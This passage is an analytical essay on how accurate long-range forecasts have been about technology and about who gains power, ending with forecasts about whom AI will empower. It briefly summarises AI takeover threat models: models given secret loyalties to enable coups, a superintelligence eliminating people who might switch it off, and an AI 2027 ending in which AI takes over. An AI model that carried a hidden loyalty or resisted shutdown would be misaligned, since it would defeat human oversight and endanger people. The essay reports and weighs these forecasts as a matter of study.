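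Some lists did better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, graded 1990s forecasts about weapons and equipment in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies were much more accurate than those about technologies meant to have a physical effect. But steady trends in computing do not guarantee good forecasts about everything that uses computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied heavily on such trends. According to assessments cited by Karnofsky, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, whereas 52% of those for 2019 were flatly false.

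### Trends, panels and role-play

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the largest comparison of methods for long-range forecasting, checked 435 forecasts from sixteen documents, including United Nations projections, NASA plans and *Limits to Growth*. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so an event forecast ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. By that rule, 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The success rate was 48% for forecasts based on quantitative trends, 41% for qualitative trends, 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion.

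This ranking is not very reliable, because the methods were used in different documents and on different subjects. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. Quantitative trends did well in a NASA report on space (19 of 28) and badly in a United Nations report on agriculture (2 of 10). Forecasts about the economy had the worst record of any subject (17 of 91), but more than half of them used scenarios, so either the subject or the method could explain the result.

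Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes wording from the 1964 report, such as the forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It also notes that forecasters seldom stated their confidence and that nobody had collected guesses from ordinary educated people at the time for comparison.

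Expert opinion looks better when the date matters less. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tested nine characteristics of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. The paper concludes that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Baran's cable survey fits this, since people did come to want home information services, but at least ten years later than forecast.

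RAND developed the Delphi survey so that a forceful colleague could not sway the other experts. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), a RAND researcher, recommended that governments and companies stop using it until someone had shown that it worked. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and objected that they had no consistent definition of an expert, asked vague questions, accepted snap judgements, and used repeated rounds that pushed people towards the group's view. Experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. Sackman admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable. He measured the method against professional standards for questionnaires and did not compare it with other ways of forecasting, so his case against the consensus is stronger than his case against the forecasts.

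In *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique*, Ono and Wedemeyer (1994) asked 25 communication experts to judge how 24 trends and 17 events stood in 1991, and compared the answers with forecasts from a Delphi survey on communications in Hawaii sixteen years earlier. The trend forecasts correlated significantly with the later judgements, and about half of the events that could be evaluated had turned out as forecast. Ono and Wedemeyer took this as support for Delphi. Wise and Albright also found that close to half of forecasts made without a panel were correct, though the questions were different, and Ono and Wedemeyer relied on experts' opinions of the outcomes rather than measurements.

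The expert surveys by Pew and Elon were not Delphi surveys, because respondents were not shown the group's answers and asked to revise their own. Of the eight statements about power whose forecast dates have passed, more respondents were right than wrong on two (surveillance and online voting), and more were wrong than right on four. The other two outcomes are unclear.

Armstrong's *Research on Forecasting* (1986) reviewed 25 years of studies and concluded that expertise beyond a minimal level is of little value in forecasting change, although it helps in judging the current situation. Armstrong did not think anyone understood the reason well, but one known weakness is that intuition handles exponential growth badly. He asked twenty business students how thick a sheet of paper would be after forty folds, and thirteen said less than a foot. If the paper is a tenth of a millimetre thick, the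 answer is about 110,000 kilometres. Vinton Cerf avoided this kind of error when he forecast internet use, because he could extrapolate from counts of connected computers.

Armstrong's review also covers role-playing, which none of the forty forecasters seems to have used. In seven real conflicts or negotiations, people who gave their opinion predicted the outcome correctly in 20% of 121 attempts, while people who acted out the parties' roles did so in 70% of 189 attempts. Seven situations is very few, but the gap is large, and forecasting power is a similar problem because the result also depends on how several parties respond to each other. Having someone play a chief of police might have helped Shirky foresee how governments would respond to protesters.

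Forecasters can also use analogies more systematically. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a procedure in which at least five experts list as many past cases as they can, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each past outcome to a possible present one. A rule fixed in advance then turns their ratings into a forecast. Lappin and Hargittai compared the web mainly with radio. If Lappin had also considered the telephone, which remained a two-way medium, he might not have expected interaction to disappear from the web.

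Combining methods also helps modestly. In the eight studies Armstrong found, averaging two forecasts from different methods gave an error 6.6% smaller than that of a typical single forecast.

### Political experts over 25 years

For the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and outsiders to put probabilities on outcomes such as whether a party would keep its majority. The possible answers covered everything that could happen, so he knew how well random guesses would do. Pew's paired statements had no such baseline, and sometimes neither statement described what happened.

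Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) summarise that project in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields or a simple extrapolation of past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic indicators. But they did better than "dart-tossing chimps", contrary to a popular exaggeration of the findings. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that varied by region and subject.

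The new part of the 2023 study uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose two things that seldom change, national borders and the list of countries with nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, reports accuracy as the chance that a forecaster rated a case where the event happened as riskier than one where it did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Every score on borders was at least 0.75.

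These are remarkable scores for 25 years, but they are probably due in part to easy questions. Tetlock and colleagues note that it took no genius to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb. The measure also depends only on how forecasters ranked the risks, so one who gave 2% to Pakistan and 1% to Iceland would score as well as one who gave 90% and 1%. The samples were small, and the specialists' lead depended on very few events. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and it vanished when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had taken place.

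Skill at short-term forecasting persists from year to year. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, the correlation between a person's performance in one year and the next was 0.65, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The best forecasters were open-minded, had trained in probability, worked in teams, and spent more time revising their estimates. Anyone can adopt these habits, but most questions in the tournament were settled within six months, whereas the effects of a new medium on power took decades to appear.

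### Why predicting a device is easier than predicting who gains

Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap communication for homes and businesses needed only one trend to continue. Forecasting who would gain from it also required knowing how people would use it, who would pay, what the law would allow, and how rivals would react. If these five steps are independent, all of them matter, and a forecaster has an 80% chance of being right about each, the chance of getting them all right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One mistake does not always make the conclusion wrong, though. Ownership can become concentrated in many different ways, which is probably another reason why general forecasts of concentration did well while forecasts that named the winner did not.

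People's choices are hard to forecast even when power is not in question. Goldstein (2011), reviewing a book by Elton and John Carey, mentions that forecasters seriously underestimated demand for the telephone, the video recorder and the web, and overestimated it for videotex and the Picturephone, AT&T's video telephone. Elton had argued in 1991 that nobody could predict with any confidence whether demand for new broadband services would be sufficient. Forecasts of adoption became reliable once a product had a growing number of users. Forecasters of power have no growth curve to extend, and they rarely get clear feedback when they are wrong. Tetlock and colleagues expect expertise to help only where experts get such feedback.

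Some things that affect power change slowly enough to forecast. The 1982 videotex study overlooked American electoral rules that are older than radio and still in force. Licensing systems and ownership laws change more often, but usually after years of public argument. The party in office changes much faster, and Bredow's hopes for German radio depended on which party would be in office when radio matured.

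Forecasters can also say something useful about rare events without naming a date. If an event has a probability f of happening in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, provided that f stays the same and the years are independent. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual risk, which comes to 63% over a century, and note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. Suppose that in 2010 someone had put the chance that the owner of a major platform would openly use it to help elect a president at 3% a year. Over 25 years, that seemingly negligible chance comes to 53%, and the calculation doesn't require knowing that the owner would be Elon Musk.

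## Forecasts about whom AI will empower

Most forecasts about who will gain power from artificial intelligence (AI) are only a year or two old, so few can be checked yet. Forecasters disagree about whether the main winners will be a few companies, governments, small groups that seize control, ordinary users or the AI systems themselves.

### Companies and governments

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that the costs of AI favour large companies. A company pays only once to train a model, and serving each extra customer then costs very little. If two companies each spend $1 billion on a model, the one with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the money, while the one with a million needs $1,000. The larger company can charge less and still have more to spend on the next model. Russell Neuman had made much the same argument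 about television programmes in 1991. But Korinek and Vipra described competition between AI companies at the time as fierce and did not name a winner.

Revenue fits their argument so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. But that figure does not show how far the two companies can decide what people say, hear or do.

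Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that governments could gain enormously from AI. Watching a population used to take a huge staff, which is why the KGB bugged only important targets. Amodei expected AI to be able to analyse everyone's messages, write propaganda for each person and steer large numbers of armed drones. He worried most about the Chinese government, but he also listed AI companies as a danger and thought democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens. Like Barlow in 1994, he started from what governments already wanted. He also had a commercial interest in one of his remedies, which was for the United States to keep advanced chips from China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are based.

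### Small groups that seize control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined a narrower danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse to help, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey only that leader. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty before ministries and armies adopt it. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

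Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's forecast is conditional, because they also propose ways to prevent the outcome, such as having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. German radio is a partial precedent, since Hitler inherited a system that Papen's government had centralised for its own use. But radio could only help persuade people, and Hitler still needed the police and the party to enforce his orders.

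### Ordinary users

The heads of two large AI companies forecast, or at least promised, that users would gain. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said his company would give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to pursue their own goals. Both had a business interest in saying so, as did Harbord and Paley, the broadcasting executives who expected their business to serve democracy.

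In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity. They expected it to take decades to spread through the economy, because companies and public bodies need time to reorganise around a new tool, and they expected people to stay in charge of it in the meantime. They also warned that governments would concentrate power if they allowed only a few licensed companies to build powerful models.

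Falling prices are one reason to expect power to spread. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a think-tank explainer, quotes Dane Vahey of OpenAI, who said that the price of AI models had fallen by 99% in 18 months. At that rate, the price would have halved about every 2.7 months. Solar power took almost 40 years to become that much cheaper. Vahey's employer sells the models, and the explainer includes the caveat "if" the figure is close to accurate.

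Open-weight models are the other reason. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that publishes them lets anyone with suitable computers run the model. The company cannot later raise the price, withdraw the copies or read what people type into them. O'Reilly's *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves* compares eight technologies and finds that only AI combines a low barrier to entry with decentralised development. The owners of social networks control all development on their platforms.

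Many people can adapt a published model, but training a leading one still takes an enormous amount of money, and somebody has to pay for it and then choose to give the model away. Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024 but wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Open models also help governments and criminals as much as anyone else. Releasing a model openly spreads power among users but doesn't determine which of them gain most.

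### The AI systems themselves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training selects AI systems that perform well but doesn't let engineers choose the systems' goals. A system far more capable than people would, they argue, pursue its goals whatever they were, and people who might switch it off would be in its way. They conclude that the system would kill everyone.

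Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would slowly lose influence as AI does more of the work, even without a takeover. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives both a reason to treat people reasonably well. That reason weakens as AI replaces people in these roles. This sort of forecast is very hard to check because it doesn't predict a specific event.

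*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, AI systems take over, and in the other, a small committee of officials and executives controls them. Kokotajlo also ran a role-playing exercise at a conference in Berkeley, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, whose writer took part. In the studies Armstrong reviewed, role-playing predicted the results of real conflicts much better than opinion did. But the players in those studies acted out existing disputes, while Kokotajlo's players also had to imagine the technology. Many people at the conference already expected superhuman AI soon, and the newsletter's writer noticed that people who think AI is practically useless were less well represented.

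| Expected winner | Forecasters | Reason | Step most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies | Korinek and Vipra | The largest sellers can spread the cost of training over more customers | Cheap rivals and open models may keep profits low |
| Governments | Amodei | AI replaces the staff that surveillance and force require | Courts and legislatures may restrain governments |
| Small groups | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Obedient AI replaces people who could refuse orders | Armies and ministries may insist on safeguards |
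| Ordinary users | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly and people stay in charge of it | AI may spread faster than they expect |
| AI systems | Yudkowsky and Soares | Engineers cannot choose the goals of the systems they train | Engineers may learn how to before AI becomes powerful enough |

### The forecast of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made a detailed forecast about technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. Amodei was one of the 26 authors. The political dangers they described were surveillance, persuasion through targeted propaganda, and deception through manipulated video. They thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states but expected it to affect public debate in democracies too.

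Forecasts that AI surveillance would strengthen state control were right. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that where they had bought more, there was less unrest later, even when the weather favoured protest.

They were also right that people would use fake video for political deception, though such videos had little effect by the deadline. In March 2022 somebody released a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The fake was clumsy, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video.

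Targeted AI propaganda was barely in use by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT opened to the public, but it came later. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation, though publication isn't evidence that any reader changed their mind.

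Brundage and colleagues would be judged right about the direction of change, but much of their forecast was cautious. They wrote that AI "may" expand these threats, and a forecast worded that way is almost impossible to get wrong.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Many people expected 2024 to be the first election year that AI disrupted. In January the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes warnings that AI could flood American voters with deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people) and invented evidence of fraud.

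The later counts were small. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world, and found no intention to deceive in half of them. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European elections. Such counts miss fakes that nobody noticed and messages in private groups, but a flood of fakes would have shown up in them.

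The warnings may deserve some of the credit. After a robocall imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024, the FCC ruled that callers needed people's consent to use AI voices. The ruling came too early in the year to tell how many calls it prevented, and the forecast of a flood was probably wrong anyway.

The Fulcrum repeated the warning for the US midterms of November 2026, and by then campaigns were using AI. The table combines counts by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, with a post-election total from the journalism organisation Poynter, which may have counted differently.

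| Date in 2026 | AI-generated political ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | Not available |
| 4 September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |
| After the election | Not available | $187 million |

The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the October figures from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the last figure from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck adds that the last figure is more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which puts the 2024 total below about $62,000.

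These are minimum figures. The Wesleyan researchers looked for AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and checking for AI visuals. But more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), so a search for disclaimers misses most of them.

A 2024 forecast that campaigns would adopt AI was therefore about two years early. Adopting AI did not necessarily give campaigns more power. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the AI-generated ads, and Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

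That is weak evidence that the ads did nothing. A president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, so the Republicans might have done even worse without them. Fox News added about half a percentage point to the Republican vote in 2000, and an effect of that size can't be detected just by looking at who won. Researchers would have to compare similar places that did and did not receive the ads. But the results do rule out a large effect. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers in a September study tended to prefer ads that people had made, which may be one reason to expect a small effect.

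Counting ads may also miss important uses of AI. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists used AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan millions of social media sites for changes in opinion, and one operative expected AI agents to call voters and try to persuade them. In 1974 Feldberg feared that a government would send different messages to different groups and see which worked best. Parties have obvious reasons to do this too, and outsiders would find it much harder to count than television ads.

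In September, Walker (2026) reported a subtler warning in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that voters would begin to doubt real recordings, which would help any politician who wanted to deny something true. Chatbots are not much help in checking whether a recording is real. In tests that the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, ran between February and August, they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, according to Ahmed, who worked on the tests. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

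AI companies also tried to influence the election directly. By the middle of 2026, super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates.) Most of the Republicans they backed lost, and so did the candidate in their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026). Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. Public First opposes those efforts, and most of the losing candidates might have lost in such a year regardless of who paid for their ads. Still, the companies' spending did not get them the result they wanted. Congressman Luther Johnson had similarly overestimated radio owners' power over elections.

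### Open against closed models

A Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023 under the title *We Have No Moat*, argued that volunteers working with open models were catching up so fast that neither Google nor OpenAI would win. It predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good.

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue tested part of the memo's forecast in late 2025 with data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models. The best open models matched the best closed ones within months of the closed models' release, so the memo was largely right about quality. But closed models still processed about 80% of the text at roughly six times the price, which implies that they earned about 96% of the revenue (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 for open models).

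Users therefore gained a cheap alternative, but the closed companies kept nearly all the money. The 20% understates the use of open models, because OpenRouter's data leave out people who run them on their own computers. But the data cover mainly developers, who can switch more easily than an office that has built its work around one supplier. The memo was partly right about power, since even 20% is a real check on owners, but it was wrong about who would profit. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion came overwhelmingly from models that customers could not download.

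### Todd's scores

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Some of the forecasts came from a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
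| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
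| Annual revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have produced quite accurate forecasts.

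Todd's forecasts were above average for the panel but still too low. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027, which earns a very bad Brier score of 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.86. He explains that he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he aimed midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If they grow by a steady multiple, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain was a sign of large ones soon. The business students who guessed the thickness of folded paper for Armstrong made a similar mistake.

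Todd thinks his revenue forecast may turn out to have been too optimistic. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though he says the result is still within the range he gave. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less favorable to optimists. Of the twelve prominent forecasts it follows, five had come due by August, and the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that missed their dates were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

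The two lists differ mainly in what they include. The ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest, just as books of expert blunders collect the worst. Three of its four misses also concern jobs that employers would have to hand over to AI, whereas most of Todd's rows concern what AI can do or what customers spend. It seems that people in 2025 underestimated the technology while some of its sellers overestimated how quickly workplaces would change. This somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though a year or two is a short test of a forecast about decades.

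Capability forecasts and power forecasts usually fail in different ways. Most of Todd's forecasters predicted the right developments but expected them too late, an error that anyone who noticed it could correct by choosing earlier dates next time. The typical forecast about whom radio, cable or the web would empower named the wrong people. Harbord, Etzioni and Gilder expected listeners, townspeople and individuals to gain influence that mostly went to owners, and changing the dates would not have made those forecasts right.

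Speed still affects who gains power, because faster change gives lawmakers less time to respond. American stations had been broadcasting for more than six years when Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, and for two decades when the FCC acted against the networks' contracts. A technology whose test score rises from 40% to 94% in nine months could be in wide use long before lawmakers pass a similar law.

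### Adjusting a forecast

The forecast that AI will put power in the hands of two or three companies contains at least three claims: that AI will do some kind of work well, that most organisations will depend on it, and that the companies supplying it will be able to decide what many others can do. Each claim needs its own evidence. Trends in AI capability are a good guide to the first and growth in paying customers is a good guide to the second, but neither can show whether the third is true.

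The power claim then needs a named group, a date and a measurement, as in "On 31 December 2030, three companies will receive at least 75% of the money that customers pay for access to AI models." Someone could check that forecast, but it measures only concentration in one market. A second question should cover control, for example whether one of the three has cut off a lawful customer for political reasons. Without it, a forecaster who got only the market right might take credit for a forecast about power.

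The forty earlier forecasts offer one possible starting rate for forecasts about AI. Those that argued from ownership scored 63%, and those that argued from a technology's features scored 9%. Another possible rate comes from the technologies themselves. At some point, a few owners or the state gained a great deal of control over all five (radio, television, cable, the web and social media), but that does not make the same outcome certain for AI.

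Laplace's rule, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a more cautious answer. It assumes at the start that every underlying rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an unbroken run of n cases, the rule follows from a short calculation:

∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = [1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

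Here p is the unknown rate, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The lower one adds up the chance of the run over every possible rate, and the upper one adds up the chance that the run goes on for one more case. With no cases the rule gives 1/2. Five out of five gives 6/7, or 86%. (Counting German radio as a sixth case gives 7/8.)

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and these were not. NBC and CBS moved from radio into television under the same regulator, cable carried the same networks, and Google owns both the dominant search engine and YouTube. Statisticians often adjust for this by reducing the number of cases to n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two of them. With five cases and a correlation of 0.375, that is 5/2.5 = 2, and for two out of two the rule gives 3/4. The 0.375 is a guess, but even complete correlation, which leaves one case, would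 give 2/3.

The table applies the same correction to the forecasters' record. The last column counts the five technologies as two independent cases and each set of forecasts as four. Both counts are again guesses.

| Evidence | Raw rate | After Laplace's rule | After also allowing for related cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control became concentrated (5 technologies) | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| Forecasts that argued from ownership (16) | 63% | 61% | 58% |
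| Forecasts that argued from features (11) | 9% | 15% | 23% |

A forecaster should choose one row rather than multiply rows together, since all three rest on the same few media. The first row suits a general claim that few people will end up with control. The others suit a specific forecast when we know only how its author reasoned. If someone argues that AI will empower ordinary users simply because it is cheap and anyone can talk to it, 23% is a fair starting estimate. The case for open models deserves a higher one, because it depends on who holds the weights and who can take them away.

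Forecasts that also name the winners deserve an even lower probability. Companies that were already large in radio won in television, but the largest winners on the web were new. Incumbents therefore won in one of two cases, which gives a probability of 2/4 under Laplace's rule. If control of AI has a 75% chance of becoming concentrated, the chance that it becomes concentrated in today's leading companies is roughly 0.75 × 0.5, or 38%. This estimate is crude because two cases can hardly support any rate, but it is a better starting point than the confidence of most essays on the subject.

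Forecasters should then adjust the number for other evidence, and AI can now help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general models like ChatGPT are about six months behind. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Forecasts about whom AI will empower are mostly conditional, since they depend on laws and customers. An AI's estimate is probably worth averaging with others, but its record on elections doesn't show how well it can predict the effects of a new technology over twenty years.

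### Does AI belong with the media?

These starting rates assume that AI is similar enough to radio and its successors for their history to apply. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) places AI in a line of technologies, from the printing press to the internet, that changed how citizens communicate and organise. In Farnam Street's podcast transcript *Benedict Evans*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes himself as "a centrist" and calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but only that. If Evans is right, the web and social media are the natural comparison.

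AI resembles earlier media in several ways. People ask chatbots for news and advice, campaigns use AI to make ads, and companies such as Google and Meta own leading platforms as well as AI models. AI also has the cost structure that favoured large broadcasters and large websites. Some earlier forecasts failed because few people bought the technology, as happened with the two-way cable services that Feldberg feared. Forecasts about AI may avoid that problem, because chatbots already have many customers.

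The case against comparing AI with earlier media is that AI also does work and makes decisions. Pournaras and colleagues note that it "increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies, and electoral systems", which no radio station did. Broadcasters gained power by persuading people, who could resist. For example, German towns without a history of pogroms sent fewer denunciations where the Nazi radio signal was stronger. Workers who heard a broadcast could still strike, and soldiers could still disobey. If AI does their work, an owner or a government may not need to persuade them.

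In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil rather than with earlier media. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and have often treated them worse, and Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and companies that rely on AI. On this view, the media record is too reassuring, because in every case the people in power still needed the rest of the population.

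But the history of other labour-saving technologies points the other way. Electricity replaced much human labour and power companies became local monopolies, yet governments regulated them and none came to run a country. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast relies on that history. Oil states also differ. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it remained one.

Someone who thinks AI is half a medium and half something new could weight the halves equally. If the history of earlier media suggests a 75% chance of concentrated control, and the other half gets 50% because comparisons such as oil and electricity conflict, the average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 62.5%. That may be too low if oil is the right comparison and too high if electricity is. It also leaves out how bad the result would be, and losing control over work and force would be much worse than losing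 control over what is on television.

The media record is no help in judging Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that AI systems themselves will gain power. None of the five media took power for itself, but a transmitter had no goals to act on, so the 1/7 (about 14%) that Laplace's rule gives for zero cases out of five is meaningless. That forecast has to be judged on how AI systems behave and how well engineers can control them.
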